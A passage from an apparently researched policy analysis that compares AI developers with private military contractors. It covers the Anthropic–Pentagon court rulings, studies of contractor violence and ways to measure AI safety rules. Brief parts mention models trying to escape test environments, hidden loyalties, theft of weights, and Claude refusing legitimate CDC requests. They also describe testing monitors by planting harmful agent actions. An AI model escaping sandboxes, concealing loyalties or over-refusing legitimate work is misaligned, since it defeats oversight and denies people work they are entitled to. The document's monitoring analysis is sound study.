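| Hostile motive | Required | Not required |
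| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted because of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The Constitution required it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |

Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would secretly damage its product. The company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each version before using it. The government no longer argued in her court that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that it had lost trust in the company, partly because of the company's statements in the press. Lin also pointed out that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which would be strange if officials feared sabotage.

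The law also requires the defence secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such explanation. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed him to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it wanted.

The D.C. Circuit applied the broader law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, without implying bad motives. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to behave in certain ways. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also replied to the argument about installed models,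 saying that the military would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape each one.

Reuters quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority thought the defence secretary could stop using Claude altogether instead of examining each possible use separately.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her opinion she argued that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it should also mean something deceptive and subversive. In her reading, Congress had not intended the word to cover a contractor that openly enforced the limits in its contract. She warned that any company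 that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also thinks the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

The rulings conflict less than they seem. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It also considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a dispute over military terms could plausibly explain. Such a dispute cannot explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, so Lin had stronger evidence of retaliation. The courts do disagree about whether Anthropic should have received notice first.

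The majority was right that a buyer of AI depends on the supplier's future decisions, and that testing might not reveal everything. But this is also true when the government buys from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic differed mainly in stating its limits openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. If courts treat openly stated limits as a security risk, companies with similar doubts will have a reason to hide them, and the Pentagon will know less about what it is buying.

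### Since the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

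For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans. Relations have not broken down entirely. Four days after losing in Washington, Amodei joined the president in signing the White House Accord on AI safety.

### Who should set the limits

The main argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but the public doesn't elect Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. An army buys from thousands of suppliers and could hardly plan an operation if each had its own list of forbidden missions. The Strategist adds that a state exists to serve all its people, while a company answers first to its investors and customers.

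Anthropic's supporters can accept all of this and still say that a company need not sell, just as a shipyard may decline to build warships. Google chose not to renew its work on Project Maven in 2018 after staff protested, and the Pentagon found other suppliers without blacklisting Google. Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs in 2016 to keep them out of executions, although executions were legal in many states. The developer also knows things about its product that the customer may not, so its warning that a model cannot safely control a weapon is useful even if the government intends to ignore it.

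These two positions are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere, because it can then decide what its army does while the company decides what it sells. Lin's ruling and Amodei's offer to help with a handover both fit this arrangement. The positions are harder to reconcile when no other company has an equally good model. The Defense Production Act might then let the government insist on deliveries, but it is doubtful that the government could also use the act to force a company to retrain a model or give up its terms of use.

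The government's case would be stronger if Congress had decided the two questions in dispute. Congress has passed no general law on how much control a person must keep over an AI weapon, so allowing "all lawful uses" would often let the Pentagon's own lawyers and officials, rather than elected lawmakers, decide in secret what was lawful.

### When the supplier is stricter than the customer

The contract reforms after Nisour Square addressed the risk that a contractor would do more than its client wanted. Cameras, route plans and incident reports help a client notice when guards use too much force. PSC.1 sets a minimum standard, so it doesn't prevent a company from being more careful than its client.

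The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause instead limits how cautious a supplier can be. A supplier that follows the law but adds a limit of its own does not qualify. Monitoring would not have helped in this dispute either, because the Pentagon already knew exactly what Anthropic's limits were.

Security companies have sometimes been stricter than their clients too. A guard company might refuse a mission because the route is too dangerous or its insurer objects. The refusal affects only that mission, and the client can usually send another company. But a limit that a developer trains into a model affects every user, including those the developer never considered. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that anyone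 at the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

A government may therefore have good reasons to object to some built-in limits while welcoming others. It could ask developers to disclose every restriction and test how often their models refuse legitimate work. These measures would address the worry about unexpected failures without requiring developers to abandon limits they state openly.

### Customers with more money than the Pentagon

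The more a company depends on government work, the more leverage the government has when it threatens to withdraw that work. Under Anthropic's agreement, the Pentagon's direct payments were worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the annualised revenue of about $14 billion that the company reported in February 2026. Blackwater, by contrast, got most of its income from the American government.

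Hegseth's order to military contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of its own contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Toh and Ayoub note that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Amazon and Google also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and obeying the order literally would have required them to stop.

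As a customer, the government has little power over a frontier developer if it can only take its own business elsewhere, but a great deal if it can make other companies do the same. Even without legal authority to order this, an official might achieve some of the same effect through a few private remarks to a cloud company that wants another government contract.

Ordinary contract terms could still improve safety. The Pentagon already checks an AI supplier's facilities and cloud security before giving it sensitive work. It could also require outside audits, prompt reports of serious incidents, and logs that investigators could use after a strike like the one on the school in Minab. Developers would probably accept such terms, because Pentagon work brings them influence over military policy as well as money, and a security clearance may reassure other customers.

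A security condition would do much more to prevent theft if it covered every powerful model a developer held. If the Pentagon required good security only for Claude Gov, Anthropic could protect that version well and leave its commercial models as they were. ICoCA membership is similarly broad, committing a security company to the code wherever the code applies, including in its work for private clients.

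The Pentagon may not want to use its power this way. Toh and Ayoub report that it has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians, and that it may lack access to the data it needs to check suppliers' systems. In public, it has mostly demanded speed and fewer restrictions from AI developers.

Private customers may have more influence than the Pentagon. Banks, hospitals and insurers buy far more AI, and many answer to regulators who already expect them to check their suppliers. If they refused to buy from a developer that had not passed an independent audit, the developer could lose much more than $100 million a year. But they would first have to agree on a standard, and each would be tempted to buy the best model even if its developer had not passed.

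## Measured effects on how contractors behave

Customers can favour careful suppliers only if they can tell which ones are careful. Researchers have used records of contracts, shootings and killings to test whether rules, ownership and supervision affect how contractors behave. The best-known result is a 72 per cent fall in violence against civilians. Officials credit the fall to the Montreux Document of 2008, but the study behind the figure supports a much weaker claim.

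### The 72 per cent figure

DCAF's *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022) states its claim in its title. Jean-Michel Rousseau, a DCAF official, went further in *Private military and security companies need to be held accountable*, writing that a government's support for the document is associated with three-quarters fewer "human rights violations".

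Both relied on Penel and Petersohn (2022), *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization in Africa, Middle East, Latin America*, which covers countries outside Europe that had a civil war at some point between 1980 and 2016. Each observation is one country in one year, up to 2011, and the main calculations use 1,224 of them. For each one, the researchers recorded who had hired companies or mercenaries and how many civilians armed groups had deliberately killed.

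The death count covers killings by any government or organised group that killed at least 25 civilians that year. It does not record whether a contractor took part, so if an American company guarded an embassy in a country where a militia massacred villagers, the villagers' deaths would count. The seventeen deaths in Nisour Square would not have reached the threshold on their own. The data on killings start in 1989, and it is unclear how the study treated the nine years before that.

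Penel and Petersohn used negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which most values are low and a few are very large. It estimates how deaths vary with one factor while holding constant others such as civil war, natural resources and how democratic the country is. The coefficients are logarithms, so −1.31 converts to e<sup>−1.31</sup>, or about 0.27. Deaths were therefore 27 per cent of the comparison level, a fall of 73 per cent, or 72 before rounding.

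| Factor | Coefficient | Ratio | What the ratio means | What the manuscript states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Montreux governments hire contractors, before 2005 | +0.90 | 2.46 | 146% more deaths | No percentage |
| Change for the same governments after 2005 | −1.31 | 0.27 | 73% fewer | 72% fewer |
| The two combined | −0.41 | 0.66 | 34% fewer | No percentage |
| Companies present | −0.81 | 0.44 | 56% fewer | 44% fewer |
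| Mercenaries present | −0.94 | 0.39 | 61% fewer | 39% fewer |
| All companies from democracies, compared with none | −0.41 | 0.66 | 34% fewer | 66% fewer |
| Rebels hire contractors or mercenaries | +0.51 | 1.67 | 67% more | 66% more |

The 72 per cent figure compares the Montreux governments with their own record before 2005, when deaths were about two and a half times as high where these governments hired contractors as in the other observations. Adding the two coefficients compares their later record with those other observations. The sum is −0.41, or about 34 per cent fewer deaths, but the study does not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

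The comparison group for the 34 per cent figure includes countries where nobody hired a contractor, as well as countries where other governments did, so even this figure does not compare good clients with bad ones.

### Why the fall may have another cause

The improvement starts too early for the Montreux Document to explain all of it. Talks began only in 2006, and governments agreed on the text in September 2008. Penel and Petersohn nevertheless counted the founding governments as committed after 2005, because they assumed these governments were already changing how they hired contractors. More than half of the period from the start of 2005 to the end of 2011 had passed before the document existed.

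The governments also chose to take part. Penel and Petersohn treated membership as a sign that a government was content with the international order and had something to lose by breaking its rules. On that theory, such a government would probably have hired more carefully even without signing. Signing might have made it more careful still, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the attitude that led a government to sign it.

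Other changes happened at around the same time. Two of the seventeen founding governments, Angola and Sierra Leone, had hired Executive Outcomes during brutal civil wars in the 1990s, and both wars were over by 2002. The calculation adjusts for civil war only by recording whether a country had one, so it cannot fully separate the effect of better hiring from the effect of an unusually cruel war ending.

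The results were similar when Penel and Petersohn used lower estimates of the deaths and when they excluded the years of civil war. They also compared each year's deaths with the previous year's hiring, in case violence was attracting contractors instead of the reverse. The Montreux result held, but the link between rebel clients and higher deaths did not. So the pattern in the data is probably real, though its cause is unknown.

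Even that pattern doesn't support DCAF's advice to join now, because the study counted only the founding governments as members and ended three years after they agreed on the text. It has no data on what happened when a government joined in 2015 or 2022. Rousseau's phrase "human rights violations" is also too broad, because the study measured only mass killing.

### Percentages that need correcting

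The manuscript also seems to report the share of deaths that remained as the size of the reduction. Where companies were present, deaths were at 44 per cent of the comparison level, a reduction of 56 per cent, but Penel and Petersohn describe it as a reduction of 44 per cent. They appear to make the same mistake with mercenaries and with companies from democracies, but not with the Montreux result. The published article may differ from the manuscript.

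The correction makes contractors look better overall, but it weakens one argument for regulation by the companies' home states. A change from no companies based in democracies to only companies based there was associated with about a third fewer deaths after the correction, compared with two-thirds before it. The calculation also included countries with no companies at all, which presumably scored zero. If so, part of the apparent benefit of companies being based in democracies may be the difference between having companies and having none.

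In the corrected figures, mercenaries also come out slightly ahead of registered companies, though the margins of error are too wide to rank them. Penel and Petersohn had expected companies to do better, because a company can lose its licence and its reputation. They suggest that individual fighters need a good reputation too, since many move between informal groups and company jobs.

These results do not show that sending contractors to a country saves lives there. Companies may avoid the most dangerous places or work mainly where a foreign government is already trying to keep order. Using the previous year's hiring does not solve this problem if the same countries were calmer in both years.

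### What the records from Iraq can show

Evidence from Iraq is closer to what contractors themselves did. *PMSCs excessive use of force and civilian victimisation* (Petersohn, 2023) uses American military field reports published by WikiLeaks to compare contractors with American and Iraqi soldiers. It gives the rates of friendly fire, meaning accidental shooting between forces on the same side. The last column multiplies those rates by the average number of casualties.

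| Force | Personnel per incident | Casualties per incident | Casualties per 1,000 personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| American troops | 420 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Iraqi troops | 347 | 1.19 | 3.4 |
| Contractors | 453 | 0.86 | 1.9 |

Petersohn concludes that contractors were on average "not excessively violent", because they had fewer incidents per head than either the American or the Iraqi army. But their incidents hurt more people on average than American ones did. Per head, contractors were involved in about three times as many friendly-fire casualties as American troops, and a little over half as many as Iraqi troops.

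Friendly fire is also a poor guide to how guards treated civilians. American soldiers may have started most of the shootings between themselves and contractors, according to research cited by Vitter in *Private Military Companies in Iraq*. Penel and Petersohn report that Petersohn's 2013 study found contractors caused no more civilian casualties on average than regular forces did. His 2011 study found that contractors' use of force improved substantially as regulation in Iraq increased.

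Vitter objects that these comparisons depend on contractors reporting their own mistakes. In the early years, the centre that coordinated the companies did not monitor their conduct, and the companies had no incentive to be truthful. New Iraqi recruits were also an easy standard for experienced former soldiers to meet. Common Dreams (2010) searched the leaked reports, found many more injuries and killings by security companies than the press had reported, and suspected that other incidents had never reached the military's system.

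After Nisour Square the records improved, but they were still a weak basis for statistics. *Opportunities to Improve Processes for Reporting, Investigating, and Remediating Serious Incidents* (2009), an audit by the special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction, found three official databases that did not agree. The military counted every shot fired and every traffic accident as a serious incident, while the embassy used a narrower definition. One military office decided for itself which reports to track. No agency seemed to know what subcontractors were doing.

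Still, SIGIR found in the fullest database that warnings and shots by guards generally became less common between February 2008 and February 2009, and that road accidents became the most frequent type of incident. This is what we would expect if the new rules on convoys and reporting had worked. But violence across Iraq also fell sharply in those months, so guards had fewer reasons to shoot.

Two companies supplied about half of the reports. They may have been the most violent, the busiest or the most honest, so a government that punished companies for filing many reports might have punished honesty.

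### Owners, instructors and supervisors

Other researchers have asked why some companies did better than others in the same war. In *Private Militaries and the Security Industry in Civil Wars*, Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2020) recorded human rights and fraud violations by international companies in Iraq from 2003 to 2019, when more than 120 such companies worked there.

Companies with publicly traded shares had better human rights records on average than privately owned ones. Petersohn's explanation is that listed companies are more open to outside scrutiny and that a scandal can damage their future business. Companies that belonged to a professional association were also less likely to commit violations, according to Penel and Petersohn's summary of the book. But companies had some choice about whether to list their shares or join an association, and careful ones might be more willing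 to do either. Listed companies might also take safer jobs.

Scott Fitzsimmons compared the company cultures of Blackwater and DynCorp. According to Professional Security's review of his work, Blackwater's guards fired at suspected threats sooner, from farther away and with more bullets than DynCorp's. Fitzsimmons attributes this to the norms that instructors drilled into recruits. Both companies protected diplomats under the same State Department contract, so its terms probably don't explain much of the difference. The department could have learned from this comparison while Blackwater was still its main supplier in Baghdad.

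The government's own staff also mattered. *Managerial capacity in conflict environments* (Tkach, 2020) studied the people the Pentagon assigned to coordinate contractors in Iraq. Many were filling in for trained managers, because the number of contracts had grown faster than the number of those managers. The coordinators checked whether companies delivered what the contracts required, but did not write the contracts.

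Tkach used military rank to estimate a manager's experience and ability to get help from other agencies. Civilian casualties were lower where managers had both. A middle-ranking officer, for example, would usually know how to run a team and whom to call at another headquarters, while an enlisted soldier might have less authority to do either.

Rank is a rough measure of skill, and the contractors did not necessarily cause the casualties. The Pentagon may also have sent its better managers to calmer places. Still, the finding fits the record at Bagram, where nobody was sure who should escort the Afghan workers. According to Penel and Petersohn, an earlier study by Tkach found that contract structure was a crucial influence on violence.

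### Did layers of rules tame the industry?

These studies mostly look at one influence at a time. Avant argues in *Governance Shifts in Security* that the Montreux Document, the industry code and the auditors' standards worked because they reinforced each other.

The Pentagon at first resisted international coordination. Its officials changed their minds partly because tracking incidents in Iraq showed them that American government contracts accounted for only a small fraction of the private security there. A guard working for an oil company could damage American policy just as badly as one working for the embassy. If every client asked for the same standard, a company would have to train its guards to meet it wherever they worked.

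According to Avant, this system "tamed what looked like a downward cycle of behavior". She compares it with efforts to control small arms, where campaigners wanted binding international law and gun-rights groups wanted no new rules. The United States sided with the gun-rights groups at a 2001 conference, and little global regulation followed. In 2000, the gun maker Smith & Wesson agreed with President Clinton to make safer guns and require more background checks. Supporters of regulation distrusted the deal, and a boycott organised by the National Rifle Association made the company's sales plummet.

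The comparison explains well why security companies accepted rules that gun makers avoided, but it is weaker evidence that guards behaved better. Avant calls it a "cursory evaluation" and judges a system partly by whether it brings the relevant groups together and coordinates their efforts. A system could do that without changing how guards in remote places behave.

The system could also fail because some American offices did not know they had a part in it. In 2015, one such office in the State Department changed its rules in a way that threatened American compliance with the Montreux Document.

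Avant, Lauder and Neu's later paper, *PMSCs and humanitarian security*, looked for an effect in data from 54 African countries between 1997 and 2016. It compared attacks on aid workers with contractor activity, using one database of contracts and another of incidents, both based mainly on news reports. Avant and her colleagues expected contractors to do less harm after 2008, once the Montreux Document and the industry code were in place.

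They found no general change. In the contracts database, attacks were more common where contractors were present, both before and after the end of 2008. In the incidents database, this link appeared only after 2008, the opposite of what they had expected. For years of conflict alone, the contracts database showed no link in either period. Whether the client was a government, a business or a rebel group made no consistent difference.

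Layered rules may still have helped, despite this result. The researchers counted attacks by anyone, not just those by contractors, and the news reports surely missed many incidents. Aid agencies and security companies may also both go where the danger is greatest. But if the rules had greatly improved the whole industry, we might have expected to see some sign of it here.

Avant and colleagues concluded that the job and the supervision matter more than the label on the company or its client. In their data, a contractor for the Nigerian government stopped a suicide bomber in 2012, while guards for a diamond company in Angola blocked a United Nations relief team in 1997. A regulator can learn very little from an average across such different jobs.

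### Two markets

Petersohn thinks the industry has split into two markets. In one, clients want guards who follow international standards, and companies with bad reputations lose work. In the other, clients such as Russia want someone to do their dirty work, and a reputation for brutality may attract business. Voluntary rules mainly affect the first market, because companies don't have to sign up to them.

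The trade in combat services supports this view. Petersohn reports that it has stayed low but fairly constant since the 1980s, despite the new rules. Robin van der Lugt, quoted in Geneva Academy's *New publication examines the effects of private military and security companies*, similarly argues that the existing rules assume a company responds to market pressure, which hardly applies when a government uses it as a covert arm of policy.

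The statistics do not establish the split as clearly as Petersohn suggests. Penel and Petersohn did not directly compare contracts from Montreux governments with those from other governments, and their data stopped in 2011, three years before Wagner appeared. The database they used, described in *The Commercial Military Actor Database* (Petersohn, Gottwick and colleagues, 2022), also leaves out Europe, so even an updated study would miss Wagner's war in Ukraine. The evidence for a lawless second market therefore comes more from what we know about companies like Wagner than from the regression.

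Governments are also a smaller part of the market than the American experience suggests. In the incidents database for Africa, local and national governments had hired the contractors in about 24 per cent of cases between 1990 and 2016. Other businesses had hired them in 34 per cent and rebels in 12 per cent. The remaining clients were aid agencies, foreign governments, international organisations and individuals. Better government contracts would not directly affect most of these jobs.

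If the split is real, the average conduct of contractors could improve while the worst companies did not change. Penel and Petersohn therefore doubt that more regulation would stop the trade in atrocities, and suggest prosecutions at the International Criminal Court instead. The court can try crimes committed in a member country, such as the Central African Republic, even if the suspect is Russian, though someone would first have to arrest him.

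### What a study of AI rules would need

To learn whether a rule makes AI developers more careful, researchers will need a count of incidents, a measure of how much work the developers' models did, and some developers or models the rule did not cover. Research on contractors has rarely had all three.

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. If a model tries to leave a test environment and fails, one regulator might call that an incident and another a successful test. California, New York and the European Union each have their own definitions, so their totals may differ even for the same model. A new reporting duty will also raise the numbers at first, just as complaints to ICoCA rose when more people knew about its procedure.

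Developers should not be the only source of incident reports. SIGIR recommended regularly comparing the military's and the embassy's databases to find companies that were failing to report. With two independent lists, researchers can also estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose developers report 40 intrusions into other companies' systems, the victims report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The developers have reported 20 of the victims' 30, or two-thirds. If they have also reported two-thirds of all the others, the total is about 60, ten more than the two lists contain together. The estimate will be too low if some intrusions are so well hidden that neither side is likely to notice them.

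**Exposure.** A developer whose models do more work will have more incidents, other things being equal. Petersohn divided incidents by the number of guards. For AI agents, a better measure might be the hours they work with internet access. If one developer has ten incidents in 100 million hours and another has five in 10 million, the second has half as many incidents but five times the rate.

The hours would also need to be sorted by risk. An agent that can change a bank's software is more dangerous than one that books meetings, just as escorting a convoy is more dangerous than guarding a warehouse. Developers already have most of this information but treat it as a commercial secret. An auditor could check the figures and publish only the rates.

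**Variation in the rules** may be the hardest requirement to meet. A developer usually sells much the same model everywhere, so a strict law in Europe could change its conduct in Texas too, leaving researchers with nothing to compare. The White House Accord gives all six signatories the same deadlines, so researchers can't measure its effect by comparing one signatory with another. Comparing the months before and after would also pick up every other change in the models, which improve quickly.

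Comparing developers that volunteer for outside scrutiny with those that don't would repeat the Montreux problem, because a developer that invites METR to criticise its safety claims may already be more careful than one that does not. Regulators could avoid this by choosing at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned pollution auditors. They might draw lots to decide which models get unannounced inspections this year and which wait until next year. A developer could likewise introduce a new monitoring system to randomly chosen teams first.

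An experiment like that could produce useful results within a year or two if incidents were common enough, such as whether a second check of the test environment reduces accidental break-ins. Developers would have to agree not to fix everything at once, and delaying a fix would be wrong if it was cheap and the danger was serious.

### Why catastrophes defeat this method

Researchers can test a law statistically only if there are enough events to count. A catastrophe, such as a model helping somebody start a pandemic, may never happen, and nobody should wait for enough catastrophes to run the test.

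A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety. If each of six developers had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of five years passing without one. Politicians could easily mistake that luck for proof that the rules were working or had never been needed.

An improvement would be far harder to measure. If a new rule cut each developer's annual risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, researchers would need about 4,700 developer-years under the old rule and another 4,700 under the new one to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With six developers, that would take more than 1,500 years, and about 70 catastrophes would occur in that time.

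This problem is milder in contractor research, because shootings in Iraq were frequent and even the worst killed a limited number of people. Still, a single massacre can outweigh years of ordinary violence in a country's figures, which is one reason Penel and Petersohn needed a special method.

Aviation regulators deal with rare crashes partly by studying near misses. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 are useful near misses, because the same careless configuration might one day release a more dangerous model. But near misses reveal only the risk of disasters that begin with similar mistakes, so they would probably give no warning of a secret loyalty or a well-hidden theft of a model's weights.

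Regulators can instead measure whether the safeguards work. They could hire a team to try to steal a model's weights, or plant a hundred harmful actions in an agent's records and see how many the monitors catch. If monitors caught 60 before a new rule and 90 after it, the rule would have measurably improved the safeguard. The result would still depend on how closely the planted actions resembled those of a capable model trying not to be caught.
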